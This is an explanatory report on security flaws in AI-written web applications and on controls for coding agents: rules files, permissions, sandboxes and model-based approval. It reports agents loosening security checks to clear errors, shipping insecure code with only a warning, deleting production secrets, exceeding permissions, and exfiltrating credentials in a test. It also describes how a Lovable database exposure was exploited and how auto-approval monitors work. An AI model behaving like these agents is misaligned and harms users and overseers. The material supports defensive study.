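Some of the 658 may have begun with an insecure instruction. A request typed into a chat usually leaves no trace in the repository, so the researchers could count an instruction as the cause only when a file or comment preserved it. They found nine such cases. One project's `CLAUDE.md` contained an instruction to disguise an OpenAI access key with a Caesar cipher so that the key could go into the repository, and the agent followed it. The cipher replaces each character with one a place or two further along, so anyone who reads the code can reverse it and run up charges on the owner's account.

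In a demonstration design, the insecure part is the plan from the start. One application kept the login tokens for another service in the visitor's browser, roughly like this:

```
function encrypt(token) {
    return base64(token)        // fine for a demo
}
browser_storage.save("login_token", encrypt(token))
```

Base64 encodes data as ordinary characters without a key, so anyone can reverse it. A script injected through an XSS flaw could read the token from the browser's storage and use it to access the victim's account on the other service. The function's name makes the problem easier to miss, because someone who skims the code will see the word "encrypt" and move on.

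Temporary code differs in that someone meant to replace it. One application's login worked like this:

```
user = find_user(email)
// TODO: check the password once we store passwords
sign_in(user)
```

When a login is left without a working password check, anyone who knows a customer's email address can sign in as that customer. The owner won't notice during a trial, because the login accepts any password, including the correct one. Of the 50 flaws in this group, 90% were rated critical or high, mostly because the unfinished part was a login or a permission check. Searching the code for words such as "TODO" before release would find the unfinished parts that are still marked with a note.

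Agents also use functions and database fields that don't exist. The program usually fails as a result and someone corrects it, which is probably why only 13 such flaws remained. In one, the agent called `createCipherGCM`, an encryption function that Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers) doesn't have. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error and carried on, so the application stored its secrets without effective encryption.

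Another 110 flaws arose because a protection covered only part of the application. In one project, the agent added a check for an access key to a new group of addresses and left 11 older ones open:

```
server.use("/api/v1", require_key, new_routes)   // key required
server.post("/extract-frames", handler)          // open to anyone
server.post("/transcribe", handler)              // open to anyone
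```

Conversely, new code can bypass a check that the rest of the application already uses. The change that adds `require_key` looks correct by itself. A reviewer can see the problem only by looking at lines that the change doesn't touch, which a diff may leave out.

Agents introduced a further 100 flaws while fixing errors. In these cases, a login failed or the browser blocked a request, and the agent cleared the error by loosening the security control that caused it. In one application, logins through Supabase, a hosted database and login service, produced an error. The agent added a second login address with a fixed user name and password written into the code. This cleared the error but let anyone who read the code log in. Karpathy's habit of pasting error messages back to the model until they stop is risky because the messages stop whether the agent repairs the login or bypasses it.

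For the remaining 72 flaws, the agent relied on the user to do something that the user didn't know about. One application exported its database to backup files that the user needed to list in `.gitignore`, the file that determines what Git leaves out of the repository. The user instead committed the files, which contained email addresses and hashed passwords, to a public repository. Deleting such files later isn't enough, because the repository's history keeps the old copies.

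The assignments involve some guesswork about what people intended, but the two researchers mostly agreed even before they discussed their differences (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The mistakes are also avoidable. When Deng and colleagues had an agent redo 70 of these tasks with a short prompt, it reintroduced the flaw in about a quarter of the runs.

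### The open databases of Lovable sites

The best-known public case is CVE-2025-48757, an access control weakness that appeared in many websites generated with Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) dates the discovery to March 20, 2025.

On a conventional website, the browser sends each request to the site's own server, where code determines whether to fetch the data and what to return. Palmer describes Lovable applications as mainly client-driven, meaning most of their code runs in the visitor's browser and outside services handle logins and storage. The browser sends its requests straight to the database service, along with a key that every visitor receives with the page.

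The key is public by design and grants few privileges. The database therefore has to decide for itself which rows each visitor may read or change. It does so through row-level security, a set of rules stored with the tables. If the rules are missing or too generous, an attacker needs only a browser:

1. The attacker opens the site and uses the browser's developer tools to see which requests the page sends. These include the database's address and the public key.
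2. The page requests only the attacker's own profile, by adding a filter such as `user_id=57`.
3. The attacker sends the same request without the filter.
4. With no rule to stop it, the database returns everyone's profile.

```
GET /profiles?user_id=57      what the page requests
GET /profiles                 what the attacker requests
```

The attacker doesn't have to sign in. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, reports that attackers could also write data to some of the projects. Superblocks, a software vendor, reports in *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* that more than 170 applications were exposed. In tests, researchers retrieved data including email addresses, phone numbers, payment status and access keys for other services. In one case, attackers could have changed a live application's payment settings.

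The repair takes two statements for each table. For a table of orders, SQL of the kind that Pluto's *CVE-2025–48757* recommends would look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own_orders ON orders
    FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

After the first statement, visitors can access only the rows that a rule allows. The second lets signed-in customers read the rows marked with their own ID. Letting them add or change orders would require further rules.

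Switching on row-level security isn't enough. A rule with the condition `true` would let everyone read everything, and a check that only tests whether the feature is on would still pass. Palmer's technical description also includes rules that don't match what the application is supposed to allow. As with the invoice page, trying out the site wouldn't reveal that row-level security was off or that a rule was too permissive.

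According to Superblocks, Palmer reported the problem to Lovable on March 21, 2025. The CVE record followed on May 30, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks the record as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

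That doesn't help a customer who has never heard of row-level security, though it may settle who is liable. Palmer attributes the flaw to the default rules in the generated projects, so a customer who changed nothing could end up with an open database.

### Veracode's tests without security guidance

An audit of existing applications can't show whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but Veracode has run the same kind of test repeatedly since 2025. The company grades the answers with its own scanner and sells security testing, so it benefits commercially when the results show that AI-written code needs scanning.

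Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its static analysis on the answer.

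The results apply to models completing single functions, without the tools and repeated attempts of a coding agent. Veracode reports that the code is almost always syntactically correct, but a function scored as secure may still not do its job. Veracode's scanner may also raise false alarms or miss flaws.

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
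| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

*Average share of tasks with secure code. The July figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and the October figures from Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.*

SQL injection can occur when a program puts a visitor's text directly into a database query, because the visitor can type something that changes the query. The safe method sends the query and the visitor's text separately, and it appears often in models' training data. Log injection is less familiar. If a program records failed logins by writing the user name to a file, a user name that contains a line break can add a second entry that looks genuine, such as a successful login by an administrator.

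Veracode attributes the gap to how much of the program a model has to take into account. A safe database query is a recognizable pattern in one place, but to prevent XSS or log injection, the model must identify which data came from a visitor and trace it to where the program displays or records it. This explanation is plausible, but Veracode's average gives these flaws equal weight, even though a forged log entry usually does less harm than a stolen database.

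The four types also leave out access control and authentication, the largest problem in the audit of live applications. Even if they covered every flaw that Deng and colleagues classed under injection, cryptography and logging, they would cover 375 of the 1,186 flaws, or just under a third. A better Veracode score is therefore not evidence that models have become more likely to check whether a user is allowed to open a record such as an invoice.

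Until recently, Veracode reported no progress on its security tests. The average pass rate was 55% in its first report, in July 2025, and 56% a year later. The later report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ranked GPT-5.5 first among 11 new models, with 68%. Veracode's spring update had argued that dramatic improvement was unlikely until models trained on safer code.

The claim that newer models bring no improvement is out of date. On October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. This was the first meaningful gain since the series began, but its size is uncertain because the October average covers 18 models, and some of the rise may come from the choice of models.

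The best score has barely moved in a year. Veracode's announcement gives 68% as the previous high, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on the same number of tasks. If each model attempts each task once, 58 secure answers out of 80 make 72.5%, which could be rounded to either 72% or 73%, so the record may not have risen at all. The average of the tested models has improved and is closer to the best score than it was in July.

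Vonk, a blogger who checked the October arithmetic, found that the 18 individual scores do average 62% but the four flaw types average only 50.4%. Vonk suggests that the number of tasks per type may differ. That can't be the reason if Veracode kept the design it described in spring, with 20 tasks for each type. In that case the published averages can't all describe the same 18 models:

```
Overall average of 62%, four equal groups       4 × 62 = 248
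Assume 100% on cryptography and SQL injection   248 - 200 = 48
Lowest possible average for the other two       48 / 2 = 24%
Published average for the other two             (18 + 12.6) / 2 = 15.3%
```

The figures by flaw type may include models from earlier rounds. If so, the newest models are better at XSS and log injection than the table indicates, and the common view that progress is limited to the easy flaws is too pessimistic. By the same calculation, a model that scores 73% overall must pass at least 46% of the XSS and log injection tasks combined.

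A separate test supports this for XSS. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the XSS tasks and that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% in August 2026. Both are far above the 15% average that Veracode published in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was still markedly weak on log injection.

In the same test, a large change in percentage can reflect only a few tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Python rose from 70% to 85% because it answered three more of the 20 tasks securely. The gain in XSS was two tasks. Over all 80 tasks the score rose by only two points, from 68% to 70%, and the scores in Java and C# did not improve.

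Java has had the lowest scores throughout. In October its average was 31%, while the other three languages ranged from 57% to 64%. Veracode suspects that models learned from a lot of old Java code written before today's safe methods were common, but it hasn't tested this explanation. A model's overall score can mislead a team that writes Java, because the same model may do much better in Python.

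## Writing security rules for the agent, and why they are ignored

More than half of the flaws in the audit of live applications violated an unstated security requirement, so an obvious remedy is to state such requirements. In one 2026 experiment, adding a few words more than halved the rate at which old flaws returned. But other studies from the same year found that agents break a large share of the rules people write for them, even when the model's input includes those rules.

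### How an instruction reaches the model

Within a session, a model works only from its context, which is the text the harness sends it on each turn of the loop. An instruction has no effect unless it is in that text.

| Form | Example | How it enters the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | A request for an invoice page that is "ready for production" | The person types it with the task |
| Rules file | A line in `CLAUDE.md` about checking ownership | The harness loads the file when a session starts |
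| Skill | A reusable folder with a security checklist for web applications | The harness usually shows the model a short description, and the model opens the rest if the task seems to need it |
| Request for self-review | "Review your changes" | The person adds it to the prompt or sends it once the code is written |

Sometimes an agent never receives the security rules written for it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, explains that Claude Code loaded the main `CLAUDE.md` automatically but did not read `AGENTS.md` by default. A team that kept its rules only in `AGENTS.md` would have given that agent no rules. Instructions can also be lost during compaction, when the harness shortens the record of a session that has grown too long for the context. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports user complaints that agents stop following standing instructions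 after compaction, but complaints don't show how often this happens.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that even when an instruction reaches the model, there is no guarantee the model will follow it. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, picking each piece from several likely continuations, and the instruction only changes how likely each continuation is.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent breaks a clear rule. In an omission, the model does not attend to the rule while writing. In an override, the model follows something more immediate instead, such as a common pattern in the surrounding code. An agent could leave the ownership check out of the invoice page because it overlooked the rule, or because it copied an older page that has no check.

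### Replaying 70 past vulnerabilities

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng and colleagues tested whether different instructions would have prevented the flaws they had found. They selected 70 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. If the original commit had also changed much else, they removed only the faulty code. They then asked an agent for the same feature and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. No prompt revealed the relevant security requirement.

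The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, in its default harness with a short request like one a non-expert would write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. With three repeats, the total was 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Configuration | Flaw returned (of 210 runs) | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
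| Prompt adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

The production phrase and the skill each cut the rate by more than half. This is unlikely to be chance, even if the three repeats for each flaw are counted as one observation. The request for self-review prevented only four returns in 210 runs, which could easily be chance. For requirements that nobody had stated, it made no difference (16 of 66 runs with or without it), while the production phrase reduced the count to 4. Perhaps an agent that overlooks the ownership check while writing a page also overlooks it while rereading the page.

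The skill did not help with temporary code that someone had meant to replace, which survived in 6 of 21 runs with the skill and 6 of 21 without it. No configuration prevented every flaw. Three identical runs gave differing results for 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, so a team that tests a new rule once and gets secure code has learned little about whether the rule works.

The detailed technical prompt raised the rate by 20 points. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally, which left less room for its own security judgment. For the invoice page, such a prompt might specify a route that takes an invoice number, looks up the invoice and returns the file. An agent that follows those steps exactly leaves out the ownership check, whereas one that has to design the page itself might include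 it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of detail in general from the effect of the particular details in these prompts. The result also isn't evidence against detailed security requirements, because the researchers deliberately left the relevant one out of the prompts.

As in SusVibes, every task had already led to a vulnerability once, so these percentages are not defect rates for ordinary work. The researchers could use only flaws whose history they could reconstruct and whose reintroduction they could clearly identify. They also report no score for whether the feature worked, so an agent that failed at the task might have counted as secure.

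The mix of flaws matters less. Unstated requirements cause 31% of the flaws in the sample but 55% of those in the audit. Weighting the results by each cause's share of the audit gives 25.3% for the baseline, 8.5% for the production phrase, 10.6% for the skill and 42.3% for the detailed prompt. The broad pattern therefore probably holds for similar web applications and models, but it may not hold for the same phrase in a permanent rules file, where the agent would see it among many other instructions.

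### Naming a risk and shipping it anyway

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of these (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. On the invoice page, it might add a comment about restricting access before launch above code that lets any customer open any invoice. A careful reviewer could act on the comment, but if the code isn't reviewed, probably nobody would read it.

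If the agents had fixed every risk they named, the flaw would still have returned in 344 runs, or 20.5% of the total instead of 25.8%. In most failures, then, the agent never mentioned the problem. Deng and colleagues looked for mentions of the risk only in failed runs. Agents may have named the risk and fixed it in other runs, so the 20.7% is not the probability that an agent ignores a risk it has named.

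### Warning the agent about a particular weakness

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the SusVibes benchmark, tested more specific security warnings, with mixed results. The experiment used 186 tasks and the SWE-agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The first version of the prompt included a general reminder to consider security. In the second, the agent chose the relevant weaknesses from a list of the benchmark's CWE types, then wrote the code with those in mind. The third told the agent which CWE type the task was designed to test.

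| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| Agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| Agent is told the true risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27.2% |

Even when the prompt named the right weakness, almost three-quarters of the working solutions were insecure. The agent also completed fewer tasks under both specific warnings. Zhao and colleagues compared the outcomes task by task and found that some insecure solutions had become secure, while some secure ones had stopped working. They suspect that the agent defends better against the risk but focuses on it so much that it neglects functional requirements or unusual cases. For example, an agent guarding against requests for files outside a folder might reject every file name that contains two consecutive dots, including a harmless one like `march..final.pdf`.

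The changes are small in absolute terms. Out of 186 solutions, the specific warnings produced five or six more secure ones and 13 or three fewer working ones. The largest of these changes are about as large as those Endor Labs saw when it repeated a run with this harness and model, so much of the difference could be chance.

The agent was also poor at guessing the risk. It chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, although most tasks had only one, and still often missed the right one. Its choices covered 56% of the true types in the working but insecure solutions, compared with 67% in the secure ones. So the agent had listed the right weakness in more than half of the insecure solutions. A list of seven candidates is weaker evidence of recognition than the explicit statements in the replay experiment, but it shows a similar gap between naming a risk and avoiding it.

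The words "ready for production" may have had a much larger effect in the replay because the models there were a year newer and because the SusVibes baseline already included a security reminder. Some SusVibes flaws are also subtle. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent's password check returned early in certain cases, so an attacker could work out from the response time which usernames exist. A general demand for production quality probably wouldn't prevent that.

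### How often agents follow rules files

Most studies of compliance look at a project's rules in general, and security rules are a small part of these. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared rules files from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in force. They picked out instructions that can be verified from the changed files, had a language model write a script to check each one, and ran the scripts on the commits that touched the relevant kinds of file.

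This gave results for 2,053 instructions, with an average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only be followed always or never. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still followed either always or never. A team can therefore learn a lot by checking which of its rules the agent never follows. Security instructions averaged 58.6%, but there were only 18 of them.

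These figures are rough. When the researchers checked a sample of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Some of the others were too strict, and some could count a commit as compliant when it contained nothing to check. The study also didn't include a comparison with agents that had no rules files, which might have followed many of the conventions anyway.

Agents seldom look for rules that the harness doesn't load for them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents tasks from open-source projects that regulate AI contributions. Without prompting, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

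Agents often don't read a project's rules even when told to. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned 823 contribution rules from 12 projects into automatic checks and tested four models in two harnesses. They gave the agents links to the policy documents and told them to read these first, but in 71.1% of runs the agent never tried to. The agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied.

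The researchers then put the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by 8.75 points on average, but the agents still violated about 34% of the applicable rules. The gain was largest for conventions that an agent can't guess. Compliance with rules about commits rose from about 62% to 89%, while compliance with rules on programming style, which models mostly follow by default, rose only from 84% to 85%. The share of tasks solved changed by no more than two points, whereas the SusVibes warnings seemed to reduce the number of working solutions.

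Whether agents follow a written rule also depends on the kind of rule. Yang and colleagues copied the exact wording of a rule into `AGENTS.md` and made sure each harness loaded the file. Three of the four agents then disclosed their use of AI more often, but compliance with rules that required running certain checks barely changed. With the rule in the file, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 2 of 26 runs. When the researchers instead sent it a message naming the rule it had just violated, it ran the checks in all 27 cases.

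Rules that required the agent to hold back had the worst results. Three of the four agents never refused to contribute to projects that ban AI contributions, even with the ban in the file, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. After a message about the violation, even the most responsive agent withdrew in only 23% of cases. In 37 runs, no unaided agent handed over a step that the project reserved for a person. A security rule such as "ask before you change the login code" also requires the agent to stop, so relying on a file to enforce it is risky.

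### Many rules and long sessions

McMillan tested whether the layout of the rules file affects compliance, using a rule too simple to misunderstand. Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment never appeared without the rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60% to 68% of functions when the rule was included, whether the file had 25 lines or 500. Neither the rule's position in the file nor a contradictory instruction in a second file made a detectable difference.

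Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code in the same session. The odds (the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying) fell by about 5.6% with each further function. Starting from 70%, a steady decline at that rate would look like this:

```
First function        0.70 / 0.30          = 2.33
Ten functions later   2.33 × 0.944^10      = 1.31
As a probability      1.31 / (1 + 1.31)    = 57%
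```

The actual decline was uneven. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in the files for the page's reusable parts dropped from 98% over the first three functions to 14% late in the session. When it added a login system, there was no overall decline. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. The rates also measure how often the agent added a marker comment, so they don't carry over directly to security rules.

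The experiment also scored only one rule, so it doesn't show that an agent can follow everything in a 500-line file at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) varied the number of requirements in general tasks that didn't involve coding agents. With eight requirements, a model that met each one about 41% of the time met all eight only 5.7% of the time. For code, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that older models' performance declined consistently as the number of instructions increased to six. Current agents may do much better on each rule, but an agent that followed each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would still comply with all ten in only about 60% of its changes.

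Agents can also start breaking a rule under sustained pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents increasingly broke their instructions when the opposing pressure appealed to a value such as security or privacy. This tendency should make agents more likely to follow security rules, but one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy.

### What to write and what to check automatically

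A useful security rule names the situation and the required action. "Write secure code" leaves the agent to guess the risk, which it did badly in SusVibes. For the online shop, a short `CLAUDE.md` might contain:

```
- Before returning a customer's record, call require_owner(record).
- Escape text from users and outside services before displaying it.
- If you notice a security problem in your change, fix it.
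  A comment or a warning is not enough.
- These rules apply to all new pages, including demos.
```

The third rule addresses the gap between naming a risk and fixing it, though nobody has measured whether such a rule works. Asking for production-ready code in the prompt takes almost no effort and has better evidence behind it. Deng and colleagues also advise people not to prescribe technical steps they don't understand. Since compliance can fall during a session, it makes sense to start a new session for each task.

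A rules file can leave out rules that agents would follow anyway and rules that conflict with ordinary tasks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file in which two rules turned out to conflict on the test tasks. One was to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a server from carrying out a repeated request twice. The other was to do exactly what the task required. Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. With a neutral file of the same length, Codex passed every test. The conflict would probably have done less harm if the first rule had specified which requests need a key.

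Rules also go out of date as the code changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which code followed the rules more often after developers updated them. If the shop renames `require_owner`, someone has to change the rules file too.

A rule is well suited to an automatic check if a program can detect violations in the code, in a command or in the running application. In Sharma's tests, turning rules into checks that report violations to the agent raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. The most urgent rules to check this way are those whose violation would do serious damage and those the agent has already broken.

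| Rule | How to enforce it |
| --- | --- |
| Never commit an access key | Scan every change for keys |
| Hash passwords with the approved function | Use static analysis to find other methods |
| Only the owner may open an invoice | Test whether a second customer gets a refusal |
| Finish temporary login code before release | Search for "TODO" and similar notes, and test the login with a wrong password |
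| Run the tests before submitting | Have the repository run them on every pull request |
| Leave the production database alone | Don't give the agent access |
| Collect only the personal data a page needs | Keep it as a written rule and have a person judge the result |

The first six rules can stay in the file once the checks exist, because an agent that follows them on the first try needs fewer rounds of correction.

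## Limiting what the agent may do

Permissions determine which files, commands, networks and accounts an agent can use. They can reduce the risk that the agent breaks or exposes something while it works, but they do little to prevent flaws in the code it delivers.

If the developer's laptop holds the password to the real database, an agent building the invoice page could erase every customer's invoices with one command while trying to recreate the invoice table. The pull request may still look fine because the deletion doesn't appear in the code. If the agent can reach only a test database, the same command destroys nothing of value. In either case, the page can lack its ownership check, since leaving out a line of code requires no special access. Permissions have only a small effect on the code itself, for example by keeping the agent out of the login files or away from an access key it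 might copy into the program.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still neglect to review its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to help.

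### How often agents go too far

An agent can do damage while carrying out a harmless request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords along with the rubbish. The paper covers 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which let them continue by default, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. The model alone doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

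The researchers kept only scenarios that offered a tempting wrong move, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of real cases in which agents misused files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all such mistakes.

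### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

The simplest permission is a list. The harness compares each command with a set of patterns, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. For the online shop, the list might amount to this:

```
run      the test suite, the code formatter
ask      installing a package, changing the database structure
refuse   publishing the site, changing the main branch directly
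```

Checking an agent's actions against a list of rules causes almost no delay, and it stops an agent that tries exactly what the list forbids. The default lists vary a lot between tools. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules for shell commands in Claude Code and 120 in Codex, but none in Cursor.

A list of forbidden or allowed commands checks the text of a command, but the harm comes from its effect. A command that builds a program looks the same whether or not one of the program's packages contains a malicious script. Many different commands can also have the same effect, and nobody can list them all. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of gap. These lists help prevent common accidents but can't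 serve as a boundary. A list of allowed commands fails more safely, because the agent must ask before running any command that isn't on it.

People find the agent's requests for permission a nuisance, however, and allow more commands in advance to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same kind of rule.

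### Asking a person

Under manual approval, the harness pauses before a risky action, shows the command to a person and waits for approval. This can stop anything the person recognizes as dangerous, including mistakes that are not on any list. It also causes the longest delays. Someone who starts a task and goes to lunch may come back to find that the agent stopped after a minute to wait for approval of a network request.

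Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and the company's August 2026 announcement puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

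An experiment in the August announcement is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

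Even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue is only part of the problem and shorter sessions would help only a little. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting a live system may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default.

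The information in a request probably also affects whether users approve it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some who reject a plan may simply want a different feature, but a plan at least states a purpose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on one line. A request that read "this deletes 4,200 invoices from the live database and cannot be undone" would be much easier to judge.

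A long record of approvals also doesn't justify letting the agent stop asking for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Many users switch the requests off anyway. According to the August announcement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips them.

### Isolated environments

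A sandbox limits what any command the agent runs can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in which the agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to every script and program the agent starts. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change any file could loosen its own network restrictions.

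Developers can keep production passwords entirely outside the agent's environment. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a restricted credential for the repository. A separate program checks each request, for example to confirm that it changes only the agreed branch, and then adds the real credential.

Commands inside the sandbox can do less harm, so the harness can run them without a developer's approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use.

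Isolation can also prevent harm when the person and the agent are both mistaken. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent cloud passwords to an outside server. The agent completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the action matched the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

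Most of the extra work is in setup, because someone has to configure each new tool and server. Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found a poorly fitting sandbox in 41 of their 290 reports, including some where the sandbox stopped test suites and builds from running. The harness may then offer to run the command outside the sandbox, and people turn the sandbox off after enough of these offers.

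Even a working sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. The agent can still delete the project's own files, so finished work needs a copy elsewhere. Approving a server also approves everything that server can do. In a case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, files left an isolated workspace through Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. Anthropic has since restricted the requests that can pass through that connection. The harness can also have vulnerabilities, so it needs regular updates. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated some in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin.

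### Approval by a second model

In automatic approval, which Claude Code calls auto mode, a second model approves or denies requests that would otherwise go to a person. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Many people therefore work under automatic approval without having chosen it.

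Auto mode handles an action in these steps:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without a check.
2. So do edits inside the project folder, because the repository's history can usually reverse them.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the checking model. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully in a second pass.
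5. If the second pass also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the agent, or hostile text in a file, from influencing the model to approve a command through those channels. But the model may lack facts it needs, such as who owns the job that a command would cancel.

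OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases and stopped for a person in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says its own check may slightly increase cost and the delay for each action.

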